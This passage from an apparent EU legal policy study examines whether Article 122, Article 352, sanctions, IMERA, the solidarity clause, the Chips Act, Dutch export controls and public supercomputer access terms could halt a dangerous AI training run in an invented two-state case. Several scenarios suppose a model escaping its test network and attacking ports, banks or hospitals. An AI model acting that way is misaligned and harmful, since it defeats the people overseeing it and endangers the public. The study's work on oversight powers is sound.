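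The Council once used Article 122 rarely. In *Article 122 TFEU*, a paper for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, Kreilinger (2025) counts five regulations based on it between 2010 and 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023 alone. Most of the six dealt with the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Marin on the blog Diritti Comparati, they included a target of cutting gas demand by 15 per cent, a cap on the revenue of some electricity generators and a "solidarity contribution" on energy companies' excess profits. The Council can therefore use the article to impose real burdens on private firms, though ExxonMobil's legal challenge to the energy measures was still pending at the end of 2025.

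In December 2025 the Council went further and used the article to impose an outright ban. The EU had frozen the Russian central bank's assets in 2022 under its foreign policy powers, and all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended it. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* removed that veto by banning any transfer of the assets back to Russia for as long as the economic danger lasts.

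The Council argued that returning the money would damage the EU's economy by paying for more war and for sabotage and cyberattacks inside the EU. The war had already reduced growth in the typical member state by 1.9 percentage points over 2022 and 2023, compared with earlier forecasts. The Council therefore considered the ban an economic measure, and a proportionate one because it was temporary and reversible. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the ban complemented the existing sanctions because it had a different aim, the stability of the EU's economy.

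Someone drafting an AI moratorium could follow the same steps, arguing that a model that escapes its test environment could attack banks or power grids, that the attacks would harm the economy, and that a temporary suspension of training would prevent them. The asset regulation names a single institution, so the Council might try to name a single company. But Russia had done four years of measurable damage before the Council acted. The incidents of 2026 caused limited harm, so a moratorium would rest almost entirely on a forecast. The argument would be far stronger if a cyberattack by an AI model had already closed banks or hospitals in several countries.

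Even then, the Commission's own view is that Article 122 allows only temporary measures, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Article 122 TFEU as a legal basis for energy emergency measures*. The Commission also holds that the article requires an emergency and may not be used to bypass the legal bases meant for normal times. That last condition is a problem for an AI moratorium, because legislators have already used Article 114 to regulate models in the AI Act.

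### Parliament's case against the defence loans

A pending case will probably show how strictly the Court applies that condition. In May 2025 the Council used Article 122 to set up SAFE, a scheme of up to 150 billion euros in EU loans for member states to buy weapons. The Parliament, which had no vote, sued in August. According to *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025), a note by the lawyers of the Council of the European Union, the Parliament argues that SAFE is really industrial policy, which the treaties cover separately in Article 173, and that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of legal basis.

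The Parliament does not object to the loans themselves. *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, the European Parliament's summary of the file, records that Parliament asked the Court to keep the scheme's effects in place. The case was still undecided in May 2026, when Andrius Kubilius, the defence commissioner, said that annulment would not automatically suspend SAFE and that the Commission considered Article 122 the only appropriate legal basis (Bonini (2026), in *Kubilius*).

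In *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, a study for the European army organisation Finabel, Chieze expects the Court to uphold the scheme but warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal. A 2025 Verfassungsblog post traces this trend to the pandemic. If the Parliament wins because an ordinary legal basis was available, an AI moratorium under Article 122 would be nearly impossible to defend. If it loses, the Council will have more freedom to use Article 122, but SAFE's optional loans to governments are still a much milder measure than ordering a company to stop work.

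The Council would learn more about its power to impose prohibitions from what happens to the asset freeze. The Russian central bank has brought its own action against the freeze (case T-150/26), according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). The bank complains that the freeze breaches its property rights and immunity, and argues that the Council needed unanimity, according to Belga News Agency's *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court*. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) also argues that the freeze is foreign policy presented as economic policy, and that it violates the principle of conferral. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the freeze but, as Kreilinger reports, put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.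 Some of them might hesitate to use the same article against an AI laboratory a year later.

### Filling a gap in the treaties

Article 352 seems suited to a technology that was not foreseen when the treaties were written. It lets the Council adopt "appropriate measures" if the EU needs to act to reach one of its objectives, within the policies the treaties define, and no other article provides the power. The EU's objectives include peace, the well-being of its peoples and scientific progress, so a moratorium on dangerous training could serve one of them. The link with trade, which is a major difficulty under Article 114, would not be necessary.

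Using Article 352 would require a unanimous vote in the Council and the Parliament's consent. State A, which sees the company in the invented case as a national asset, could therefore veto the moratorium alone. Germany's representative could not vote in favour until the German parliament had passed a law approving the measure, because Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the article is too open-ended to use without one. In 2013 the Commission proposed using Article 352 to ban food from cloned farm animals, but the Council never adopted the law.

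Measures under Article 352 may not harmonise national laws where the treaties exclude harmonisation, so opponents could again raise the arguments about civil protection and health. The measures also may not pursue foreign policy aims. If all 27 governments agreed, however, the article would be the soundest legal basis for an outright ban on training, including training for purely internal use.

### Sanctions and the ban on RT

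Article 215 allows the EU to cut economic relations with foreign countries and to sanction people, companies and other groups. The Council must first take a foreign policy decision, normally by unanimity. It can then put the sanctions into effect through a regulation adopted by qualified majority, and it only has to inform the Parliament.

Sanctions can shut down a business inside the EU within days. On 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council forbade cable companies, internet providers and platforms to carry RT, the Russian state broadcaster. One of the channels belonged to RT France, which was based in France and held a French broadcasting licence. RT France argued that only the French regulator, not the Council, had the power to silence a broadcaster.

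The EU's General Court, which hears such challenges first, rejected RT France's challenge in July 2022 (case T-125/22). It found that the EU could act even though national regulators had their own powers, because those regulators could not impose a uniform and immediate ban across the Union. It also found the restriction on free expression proportionate, because the Russian state controlled RT and used it to support the war, the ban was temporary and reversible, and RT France could still carry on other work, such as research and interviews. The Council had banned distribution but not production, so the equivalent for an AI company would be a ban on access to its model, not on training it.

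The RT case therefore shows that the Council can act quickly, and against a company with its seat in the EU, but it is a poor precedent for sanctioning the company in State A. The Council sanctioned RT as an instrument of a hostile government. Unless a foreign state controlled the company in State A or used its model against Europe, a sanction would have no foreign policy aim, and the Court could annul it as an attempt to regulate industry through sanctions.

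The EU can more easily target laboratories outside Europe in law. Since 2019 it has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks that pose an external threat, under which the Council can freeze the assets of those responsible. That regime was written for hostile hackers and would be a poor fit for an accident during a safety test. The Council could create a new regime for dangerous AI and forbid European firms to supply or pay a foreign developer. But all 27 governments would first have to agree to treat that developer, quite possibly an American one, as a foreign policy threat. Even then, the developer could continue the training run abroad without its European customers.

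## What do the EU's general emergency arrangements allow?

A moratorium or a new sanctions regime would require governments to adopt rules in the middle of a crisis, but the EU also has emergency arrangements that it prepared in advance. The broadest is the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), or IMERA, which has applied since 29 May 2026. IMERA exists to keep goods, services and people moving across borders during a crisis. It contains no general power to shut anything down, including a dangerous AI training run.

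IMERA grew out of the first months of COVID-19, when governments closed borders, banned exports to one another and changed their rules so often that companies could not keep up. Trade between member states fell by 24 per cent from May to June 2020, according to *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA)*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Ragonnaud, 2024). A dispute with AstraZeneca over late vaccine deliveries in 2021 added to the pressure for a law (Insurance Journal, 2024).

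Moberg's *Internal Market Emergency* concludes that governments caused most of the emergencies that inspired IMERA through their own responses to a disaster. On this reading, IMERA mainly protects the single market and only indirectly protects the people who live in it.

### From early warning to emergency mode

IMERA has three levels of alert. The lowest, contingency, is permanent. Each government has a liaison office that must warn the Commission and the other states of any incident that could significantly disrupt the single market. The Commission runs crisis exercises, including a stress test at least every two years, and encourages companies to draw up crisis plans. A board of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, advises on this work. According to Paulic's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*, the board's first formal meeting, set for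 4 June 2026, was to discuss how events in the Middle East were affecting supply chains.

Vigilance mode is for a threat that could become an emergency within six months. National authorities then monitor the supply of goods and services that the Council has listed as critically important. They also ask companies for information, but the companies may decline.

Emergency mode requires a crisis that has already severely disrupted free movement, or has severely disrupted supply chains in a way that has led or will probably lead governments to adopt differing measures. The Commission and the Council need "concrete and reliable evidence" that the crisis is obstructing the movement of goods, services or people and affecting at least one vital sector. They also consider how many companies and users the crisis affects, whether substitutes exist, and whether companies have failed to solve the problem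 voluntarily.

For both modes, the Commission makes a proposal, taking the board's opinion into account, and the Council decides. IMERA sets no voting rule, so the treaties' usual rule of a qualified majority applies. The Council can activate a mode for up to six months and extend it by up to six months at a time. It must keep the Parliament informed, but the Parliament has no vote. State B would need the Commission's support to obtain emergency mode, and State A could not block it alone.

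### What the Commission can do in emergency mode

The Commission can use its main powers only after the Council activates emergency mode and lists the "crisis-relevant" goods or services that the EU needs for its response. The Commission must then adopt a separate measure that names the items it covers. This measure lapses when emergency mode ends.

One such measure is a request for information. The Commission first asks companies to answer voluntarily. If it still lacks what it needs, it can send formal requests with a deadline of up to 20 working days. It may ask about production capacity, stocks, expected output over the next three months and supply disruptions. A company may refuse if answering could significantly disrupt its operations, but it must give reasons. IMERA sets no fine for failing to answer. The Commission may not ask how safe a product is, so it would learn far more about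 a frontier model from a request under the AI Act.

During a severe and persistent shortage of a listed product, the Commission can also send a manufacturer a "priority-rated request" to produce or supply it ahead of other orders. The request must state that the company is free to refuse, and the company need not explain a refusal. If it accepts, the Commission's order takes precedence over the company's other contracts, and customers whose deliveries are late as a result cannot claim damages under the law of a member state.

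A company can be fined for failing to carry out a request only if it had expressly accepted the request and acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The maximum fine is 100,000 euros, or 25,000 euros for a small or medium-sized firm. Fines under the AI Act can be far higher.

The Commission can activate emergency procedures in EU product law to get listed products in short supply onto the market faster, not to keep them off it. National authorities may then allow a product onto their market before it has completed the usual checks, if those checks are taking too long and the product meets the safety requirements.

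The Commission's remaining tools are recommendations and purchases. It can recommend that governments share scarce supplies, speed up permits or help factories expand. If two or more governments ask, it can buy goods and services for them in either vigilance or emergency mode.

The Commission could not use a priority-rated request to make the data centre drop the training run in State B, even if governments urgently needed its computing power to trace a cyberattack, because these requests cover only goods and computing time is a service. The Commission and governments could instead offer to rent the data centre's whole capacity through joint procurement, which does cover services. The operator would have to agree, and it might owe the company damages, because the protection from such claims applies only to priority-rated requests. If the operator did agree, the company would have no machines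 there to train on, but it could still look for machines elsewhere.

IMERA also excludes much of what a training run needs. It does not cover semiconductors, which have their own crisis rules in the EU Chips Act, or electricity and other energy products. It does not cover defence products either, and it repeats the treaties' national security clause.

### The compulsory orders that legislators removed

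The Commission had wanted stronger powers. Its September 2022 proposal, then called the Single Market Emergency Instrument, would have let it oblige a company to accept a priority order in exceptional circumstances, after considering the company's reasons for refusing. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Single Market emergency instrument*, companies would have had to comply or explain the "grave reasons" that prevented them. The Commission could have fined companies that ignored an order or a compulsory information request.

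Before the Commission published its proposal, nine governments, including those of Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands, warned that the plan could exceed the EU's authority, according to *EU seeks power to force order fulfillment during supply chain emergencies*, a Bloomberg report on a leaked draft carried by SupplyChainBrain. The draft set fines of up to 1.5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover for each working day it failed to comply. The published proposal lowered the ceiling to 1 per cent of daily turnover, Agence Europe reported.

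Industry groups objected to the compulsory measures. Ragonnaud records that BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, considered them disproportionate and wanted a law that only protected free movement. Car parts suppliers said governments lacked the experience to manage supply chains. SMEunited, which represents smaller firms, warned that forcing companies to increase production could bankrupt some of them. The Swedish parliament asked how the proposal's rules on access to important goods fit its legal basis, a question that would also arise for any EU law on AI training.

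In June 2023, all but two governments backed a negotiating position that significantly narrowed the proposal, according to Agence Europe. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in February 2024. *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* (Somssich, 2025) calls the provisions on orders without a company's consent the most problematic part of the proposal and notes that legislators rewrote them. Legislators also dropped binding targets for national stockpiles and gave the power to activate vigilance mode to the Council instead of the Commission.

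Even the 2022 version would not have let the Commission order a company to stop its work. The Commission could have ordered a company to make masks or spare parts, which might have displaced other work in the same factory, but only to relieve a shortage. Many governments refused to let the Commission compel companies to supply urgently needed goods, so they would probably hesitate to let it shut down a laboratory.

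### Could an AI incident count as a crisis?

IMERA defines a crisis as an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event, natural or man-made, "of extraordinary nature and scale". The event must also have, or be able to have, a severe effect on the single market, and it must disrupt free movement or supply chains. An AI incident could meet this definition. The preamble gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example, alongside forest fires and earthquakes. *The EU’s single market emergency instrument*, the Council of the EU's overview of the plan, lists "security concerns" among the kinds of crisis the plan was meant to address.

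The known incidents of 2026 would not allow the Council to activate emergency mode, because they did not disrupt trade across the EU. But if the model in State B escaped from its test network and disabled the software that several large ports use to clear containers, goods would pile up, factories would run short of parts, and governments might reserve what they had for their own companies. The Council could then activate emergency mode.

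A company would probably fail if it argued that an AI accident is not "unexpected" because laboratories and heads of government have publicly warned of one. The preamble requires only that the event be "reasonably unexpected", and its list includes forest fires, which southern Europe has every summer.

Harm to people alone is not enough for the Council to activate emergency mode. For example, it could not do so if an AI system caused an accident that killed many people in one city but did not interrupt trade.

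The training run would be even harder to classify as a crisis, because nothing has happened yet. Vigilance mode fits better because it is meant for threats. Given good evidence that the model could cripple cloud services within six months, the Council could list those services as critically important. But national authorities would then monitor the supply of cloud services, not the model. They could ask the data centre operator about its spare capacity, but the operator could decline to answer.

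IMERA's wording leaves room for litigation. It defines "crisis" and "emergency mode", but not "internal market emergency". Moberg finds that the Commission and the Council would have to infer its meaning from several articles that use "severe" and "significant" inconsistently. The Court of Justice can review the Council's decision to activate a mode, so a company or government could ask it to settle what the term means. Somssich asks whether a law so closely shaped by the pandemic is flexible enough for other kinds of crisis.

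For AI, the more basic problem is that the measures available after activation would not necessarily stop the model. In the ports example, the Commission could help governments find replacement equipment and discourage them from hoarding while the model that caused the damage was still running.

### Could emergency mode count against a government that orders a halt?

Emergency mode may do more to restrict a government that halts an AI project than to help it. Articles 20 to 23 limit what governments may do in response to an internal market emergency. Article 20 requires their measures to comply with EU law, so they must be justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Governments must lift them as soon as they are no longer needed. Article 21 prohibits certain measures outright, including some that a government might otherwise try to justify under ordinary free movement law.

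Several of those prohibitions could affect an order by State B to close the data centre. The order would need an end date, because Article 21 forbids measures with no time limit. State B could not treat the company worse for having its registered office in State A, so it would have trouble justifying the order if it let a domestic laboratory continue a similar run. It also could not restrict cross-border services in a way that caused shortages of anything on the crisis list.

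An order against the training run alone would be fairly safe on that last point, since an unreleased model has no customers. Shutting down the whole building would be riskier, and could be unlawful if it also hosted cloud services that hospitals in other states relied on and the Council had listed those services. A model already on sale might also be listed, for example because governments were using it to find and repair the software flaws that attackers had exploited. A national order that cut off foreign customers would then be very hard to defend.

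Article 20 also requires governments to inform those affected before a measure that restricts free movement takes effect. If State B warned the company that it was about to close the data centre, the engineers could send the latest saved copy of the model abroad. State B would need to show either that its order did not restrict free movement or that it could give notice and secure the copies at the same moment.

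The other two articles matter less. Article 22 lets the Commission provide forms and digital tools to help essential workers cross borders. Article 23 requires governments to send one another the text of emergency measures that restrict the movement of people, so State B would not have to share an order that only stopped machines.

In its defence, State B could rely on national security, which IMERA leaves to the states. It could also argue that its order did not respond to an internal market emergency. Moberg shows that the wording permits this argument, because Articles 20 and 21 apply only to measures that respond to such an emergency, and a government may be dealing with a separate emergency of its own. But he warns that Article 21 would lose its meaning if courts accepted this argument too readily.

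In an AI case, whether the two articles apply would probably depend on what caused the emergency. If the Council had activated emergency mode over shipping in the Middle East, and State B closed the data centre because of the model, the closure would be unrelated to the market emergency and the articles should not apply. If the model had caused the emergency by attacking ports, State B could hardly deny that its order was a response. Even then, an order issued a week before emergency mode began would arguably fall outside Article 21, because that article forbids governments to introduce certain measures during emergency mode.

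The 2022 proposal would have let the Commission order a government to withdraw a restriction, but the final law omits that power. To enforce the law, the Commission would have to use the ordinary infringement procedure, which often takes years, so the company might do better to ask a court in State B to suspend the order.

National halts could themselves cause the emergency. If an alarming incident led ten governments to block the same AI model on different conditions, and businesses that relied on it could no longer serve customers abroad, the bans might be serious enough obstacles to justify emergency mode. Moberg similarly argues that when an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010, the reason to activate emergency mode would probably have been the flight restrictions rather than the ash. However, a qualified majority would have to vote to activate it, and governments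 that had just imposed the bans would have little reason to support that.

### Alerts, meetings and outside help

The EU's many other general arrangements are for coordination. *Not just an addendum* (2026), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), describes European preparedness as still fragmented. If the model left the data centre in State B and started to disable hospital computers in several countries, each arrangement would contribute something, but none would let EU officials switch the model off.

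Technical specialists would probably be the first to notice an attack. The EU's plan for cyber crises, which the Council adopted in its current form in June 2025, sets out who should talk to whom. National incident response teams exchange details of the attack, such as the software flaws it uses. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, assesses the wider effects and prepares options for political leaders. The plan is a recommendation, so it gives nobody a new power and governments can depart from it.

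Governments can also request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private cybersecurity firms that the EU has under contract to respond to serious incidents. The firms could help hospitals remove the intruder and restore their records. They could not enter the data centre unless State B or the operator let them in.

Since 2006, the Commission has used an alert system called ARGUS to link the departments that deal with different kinds of emergency. In a major crisis that affects several policy areas, the Commission's president can activate the system's second phase and convene a crisis committee. The AI Office, the cybersecurity staff and the health department would then work from the same information. ARGUS is an internal procedure and creates no powers over companies, but it could help the AI Office decide sooner whether to use its powers under the AI Act.

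Ministers would meet through the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the Council's arrangement for crises that need a political answer. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR, and other governments can request activation. At the lower level of activation, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service combine reports from governments and agencies into a common analysis. At full activation, the presidency also calls round-table meetings of the affected states, the EU institutions and outside experts, who prepare proposals for ministers. The Council has used the IPCR for the 2015 refugee crisis, the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

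States A and B could meet through the IPCR within hours. State B could present its evidence and ask State A to order the company to stop, but State A could refuse. The Commission could explain what it was able to do under the AI Act. According to IMERA's preamble, governments used the IPCR during the pandemic to exchange information and coordinate some actions, but acted independently in other situations. A meeting could also help prepare an emergency measure under Article 122, which the Council would still have to adopt through the normal procedure.

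Practical help would come through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, which arranges assistance after disasters. A government that cannot cope alone asks the 24-hour Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels for help. Other countries then offer teams and equipment, and the EU can add supplies from its own reserve, rescEU. The mechanism also works outside Europe. When the Middle East crisis worsened in early 2026, the Commission used it to support the evacuation and repatriation of Europeans, according to its *Read-out of the Security College of 2 March 2026* (2026).

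After an attack on hospitals, the mechanism could supply generators, medical teams and beds for evacuated patients. The government that asks for help directs the work on its territory, so foreign teams could not close the data centre on their own initiative. If State B wanted them to help with a closure, it would need the power under its own law to order one.

### The solidarity clause

The strongest promise of help is in Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the solidarity clause. It obliges the EU and its member states to act together when a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. The EU must mobilise "all the instruments at its disposal", including military resources that member states make available.

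A 2014 Council decision defines a disaster as a situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. An AI model that disabled hospitals would probably meet that definition. The 2013 cybersecurity strategy from the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief had already stated that a particularly serious cyber incident could be enough for a member state to invoke the solidarity clause.

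But the affected state's political authorities must first request help. Under the 2014 decision, they can do so only after trying the available national and EU tools, and only if they consider that the crisis clearly overwhelms the state. They send the request to the Council's presidency and the Commission's president, and the request automatically activates the IPCR. The Commission and the foreign policy chief then identify EU resources that could help and propose any further measures.

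The clause also covers prevention, but only of terrorism. A company that trains a model for commercial sale is not a terrorist group, so the EU could not use that part of the clause against it merely because it feared an accident. If a terrorist group took control of the model, the EU would have to act, but again only with the instruments it already had. Moberg points out that Article 222 creates obligations but gives the EU institutions no special emergency measures. The Commission therefore could not use it to acquire a shutdown power that the AI Act lacks.

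After asking for help under the clause, State B could argue that the only useful assistance would be for State A to order its company to stop running the model. State A would have to help in some way, but the governments recorded in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty that the clause does not affect each state's right to choose the most appropriate means of meeting its duty. State A could therefore send engineers and money and leave the company alone, though refusing to use an easy means of ending the attack would be hard to reconcile with the general duty of cooperation in the treaties.

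No government appears to have invoked the clause. After the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, which were close to the case the clause was written for, France instead invoked the mutual defence clause in Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union. That clause gives the EU institutions no formal role, and France negotiated directly with other governments for the help it wanted.

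## Could public authorities withhold chips and computing power?

If no EU institution can order a training run to stop, public authorities might try to cut off the computing power it needs. The EU has emergency powers over chip production, the Dutch government licenses exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and the EU and its member states own several of Europe's largest computers.

### The crisis stage of the Chips Act

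IMERA leaves out semiconductors because the EU Chips Act, Regulation 2023/1781, has its own alert level for them, called the crisis stage. The Act sets two conditions for activating it. Disruptions to supply or trade must be causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for making them. The shortages must also seriously harm critical sectors by preventing them from obtaining, repairing or maintaining essential products. The Act lists 13 critical sectors, including energy, health, banking, defence and digital infrastructure.

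If the Commission finds concrete and reliable evidence of such a crisis, it consults the European Semiconductor Board, where each member state has one vote. It may then propose that the Council activate the crisis stage. The Council decides by qualified majority and can activate the stage for up to 12 months and extend it. The Parliament only receives reports. The threshold is high, and the Council did not activate the crisis stage even in late 2025, when a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies to carmakers.

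Once the crisis stage is active, the Commission can require companies in the semiconductor supply chain to report what they can produce, how much, and what is disrupting production. A company that intentionally or through gross negligence gives false information or misses the deadline can be fined up to 300,000 euros, or up to 50,000 euros if it is a small or medium-sized firm.

The Commission can also issue a priority-rated order, which requires a factory to make particular chips ahead of its other work. IMERA leaves a company free to refuse such a request, but a factory that refuses an order under the Chips Act can face a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day, or 0.5 per cent for a smaller firm. As under IMERA, the order overrides existing contracts and protects the factory from claims over late deliveries.

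The Commission can bind only some factories in this way. Most are "first-of-a-kind" plants that applied for a special status under the Act, which brings faster permits and easier access to public support. These plants are either integrated production facilities, which may make chips for their own products, or open EU foundries, which also manufacture for unrelated companies. A plant that loses its status stays bound for as long as the status would have lasted. The Commission can also bind chipmakers that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money, and in some cases those that have received a similar order from a foreign government.

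The second group could be large. The European Commission has approved more than 20 national subsidies for first-of-a-kind chip plants, with combined public and private investment of over 33 billion euros, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*.

Even for these plants, a priority-rated order is a last resort. The Commission must first hear the company and set a fair price, and it may not issue the order if the plant lacks the capacity or if the order would cause particular hardship. Only critical sectors and their suppliers can benefit, and only if they had already taken sensible precautions against a shortage.

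Finally, the Commission can make joint purchases, much as it can under IMERA. It can pay for a factory's production in exchange for first claim on the output.

### What the Chips Act could do to an AI project

The Act was written to get chips to hospitals and power stations. If an AI company was waiting for chips from a bound factory, a priority-rated order for medical equipment could delay them. The crisis stage could slow an AI project only in this way, and at present it would hardly ever do so, because European factories do not make the chips that frontier developers need. The European Commission's proposal to replace the Act, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), puts the EU's share of world chip production below 10 per cent and describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. Science|Business quotes Pierre Chastanet, a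 Commission official who works on chip policy, as saying that a data centre needs processors, AI accelerators and memory, "exactly the three categories of semiconductors that we don't have in Europe".

The Commission also could not use a chip shortage as a pretext for withholding chips from an AI project. The Act allows only emergency measures that are necessary to relieve serious disruption in critical sectors, not measures to contain a dangerous model. The Court of Justice can annul a decision if the institution used its power for a purpose other than the one it was given for.

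The measures also do not apply to chips that a customer has already installed. Although the Commission can tell a factory what to make next, it cannot take processors from a data centre. The company in the invented case already has its chips running in State B, so the crisis stage would not interrupt its training run.

It might even help the company. Digital infrastructure, which in EU law normally includes cloud and data centre services, is a critical sector. During a shortage, the operator in State B could therefore ask the Commission for priority in buying European-made chips, such as those used in its power equipment.

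### The 2026 revision

The Commission's proposal of June 2026 would not change this much. It keeps the conditions for the crisis stage, the Council's vote, the 12-month limit and the maximum penalties. The main new power would let the Commission demand data from individual companies before any crisis stage begins, once the European Semiconductor Board has held an emergency meeting. The same fines would apply. The power would cover any company in the chip supply chain that sells products or services in the EU, so the Commission could send a request to Nvidia in California. Companies that join a new data-sharing platform would be exempt. The Commission could ask only for what it needs to judge the risk of a shortage, but the answers might also help it estimate how many AI chips are reaching Europe.

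The proposal would also let the Commission impose priority-rated orders on a wider class of "European semiconductor technology initiatives", which could include chip design and packaging, and on designated "strategic projects". Plants that already have their status would stay under the 2023 rules. One strategic project would be Europe's first factory for the most advanced chips, including AI chips, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. If that factory is built, a priority-rated order could for the first time require a plant to make other chips before AI chips, though still only during a shortage.

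None of this is law yet. Ministers debated the proposal on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026), and the institutions aim to adopt it by mid-2027.

### Dutch control over chipmaking machines

Europe does have one strong source of leverage over the supply of AI chips. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI processors, depends on these machines.

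The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets common rules and a common list for exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, but the authorities of the state where the exporter is established decide on each licence. The Dutch government therefore decides where ASML may export its most advanced machines, and the Commission cannot overrule it on an individual licence. A government can also require licences on public security grounds for goods that are not on the list. The Netherlands has done this since 2023 for some of ASML's older machines, and it has not allowed the company to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

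Refusing licences for Taiwan, South Korea and the United States as well would eventually slow frontier AI everywhere, which no other European measure could do. But the Dutch government would severely damage the country's most valuable company and its closest allies, and it would have to justify each refusal on grounds of security or foreign policy. Chipmakers would also keep using the machines they already have, so a ban would not stop a model that is about to finish training. Those machines would gradually deteriorate if the Netherlands also blocked spare parts and servicing.

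Export controls might be more useful against the model itself. The dual-use regulation covers software and electronic transfers, so a government could try to make a company get a licence before sending a saved copy of a dangerous model outside the EU. That would make it harder for the company to evade a halt by continuing training in Texas. But State A, where the company has its seat, would normally decide on the licence, and the rules mostly do not cover transfers between member states.

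### Who controls Europe's public supercomputers?

A government can refuse to let an AI project use its computers even if it has no power to regulate AI. The most important public owner of such computers in Europe is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg that the EU runs with more than 30 countries and several industry associations. It was set up under the treaty article on joint research ventures, so it can build and share computers but has no authority over private laboratories.

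EuroHPC owns the largest supercomputers it has helped to fund and co-owns smaller ones with their host countries. Other organisations run them. For example, the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich operates JUPITER, which EuroHPC owns. The EU paid about half of JUPITER's cost of roughly 500 million euros, and German authorities paid the rest.

Computing time on a EuroHPC supercomputer is divided according to who funded it. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share, which for a machine like JUPITER is up to half, and the host country allocates the rest. A company that EuroHPC turned away from JUPITER could still apply for time from Germany's share, so a ban would work only if both refused. The Commission and the participating countries each hold half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, so the Commission could not impose a new access policy alone.

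Companies that develop AI mostly get access to these machines through the AI Factories, 19 centres that combine a supercomputer with technical support. Start-ups and smaller firms can apply for free computing time to develop new products. The options are a small allocation for beginners, a "fast lane" for up to 50,000 GPU hours, and a more demanding procedure for larger projects. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour. Allocations last only months.

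The amounts are small by the standards of frontier AI. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, won two million GPU hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI in a EuroHPC competition and used them to train a 30-billion-parameter language model. The model in the invented case would need far more GPU hours.

The terms of use at supercomputing centres commonly let the operator block an account that breaks the rules or threatens the system's security. If a model in training on JUPITER tried to break out of its network, the staff in Jülich could cut it off immediately, without having to prove that it had infringed the AI Act or wait for the Council to vote.

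A model that causes no problems on the machine but could be dangerous elsewhere is a harder case, because its developer may not have broken any rule. EuroHPC's simplest option would be to let the developer's allocation run out and reject the next application. Ending the allocation early would be more open to challenge. As an EU body, EuroHPC must give reasons for its decisions and act proportionately, and a company could ask the EU courts to annul them. EuroHPC could reduce that risk by including a right to suspend dangerous training runs in its access terms in advance.

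### The planned gigafactories

The seven AI gigafactories would be much larger than the existing public machines, but less public. The Commission has described a gigafactory as a site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER has.

Regulation 2026/150 extended EuroHPC's legal framework to AI gigafactories at the start of 2026. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the European digital policy think tank Open Future, puts the investment at four to five billion euros or more per site and notes that the tender asks for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Private consortia will therefore build and run the sites. The regulation allows public funders to contribute directly to the investment or guarantee demand by buying computing time.

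The EU hopes that it and the member states will provide over 10 billion euros for AI gigafactories, and that this will attract another 20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. The public share would then be about a third. But when the call for bids opened in July, only about one billion euros had been committed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

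Portugal's plans for a gigafactory at Sines show how small the public share of a site could be. Portugal has set aside up to 200 million euros for computing time there, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The total of up to 400 million euros would equal 8 to 10 per cent of an investment of four to five billion.

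A public body that buys computing time can decide who uses its hours, or leave them idle. It has no say over the hours the operator sells to others unless the contract gives it one. Portugal and EuroHPC could withhold their own hours at Sines, but this would not affect the invented company's training run if the company rented private capacity there.

The funders could go further and, for example, contractually require the operator to suspend any customer's training run if the AI Office warned of a serious risk. The operator would agree to this in return for public money, so the EU would not need a new regulatory power. This is therefore one of the easier ways to create a real power to halt training in Europe, at least at the sites that accept the clause. But developers would be wary of a data centre that might cut them off in the middle of a run costing hundreds of millions of euros, and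 investors are already hesitant. EU procurement rules also limit how far the authorities can change the terms of a tender once it is open, so they might have to wait for a later call to add the clause.

The first call has gone slowly. Bids were due on 12 November, but none had arrived by late October and the deadline moved to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Some consortia then came forward. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-November that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton were preparing a joint bid. Further public money depends on the disputed EU budget for 2028 to 2034, particularly a proposed European Competitiveness Fund that António Costa expects to be decisive, according to Xinhua. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to HotNews's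 *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026), which looks optimistic given the delays.

### How much of Europe's AI compute is public?

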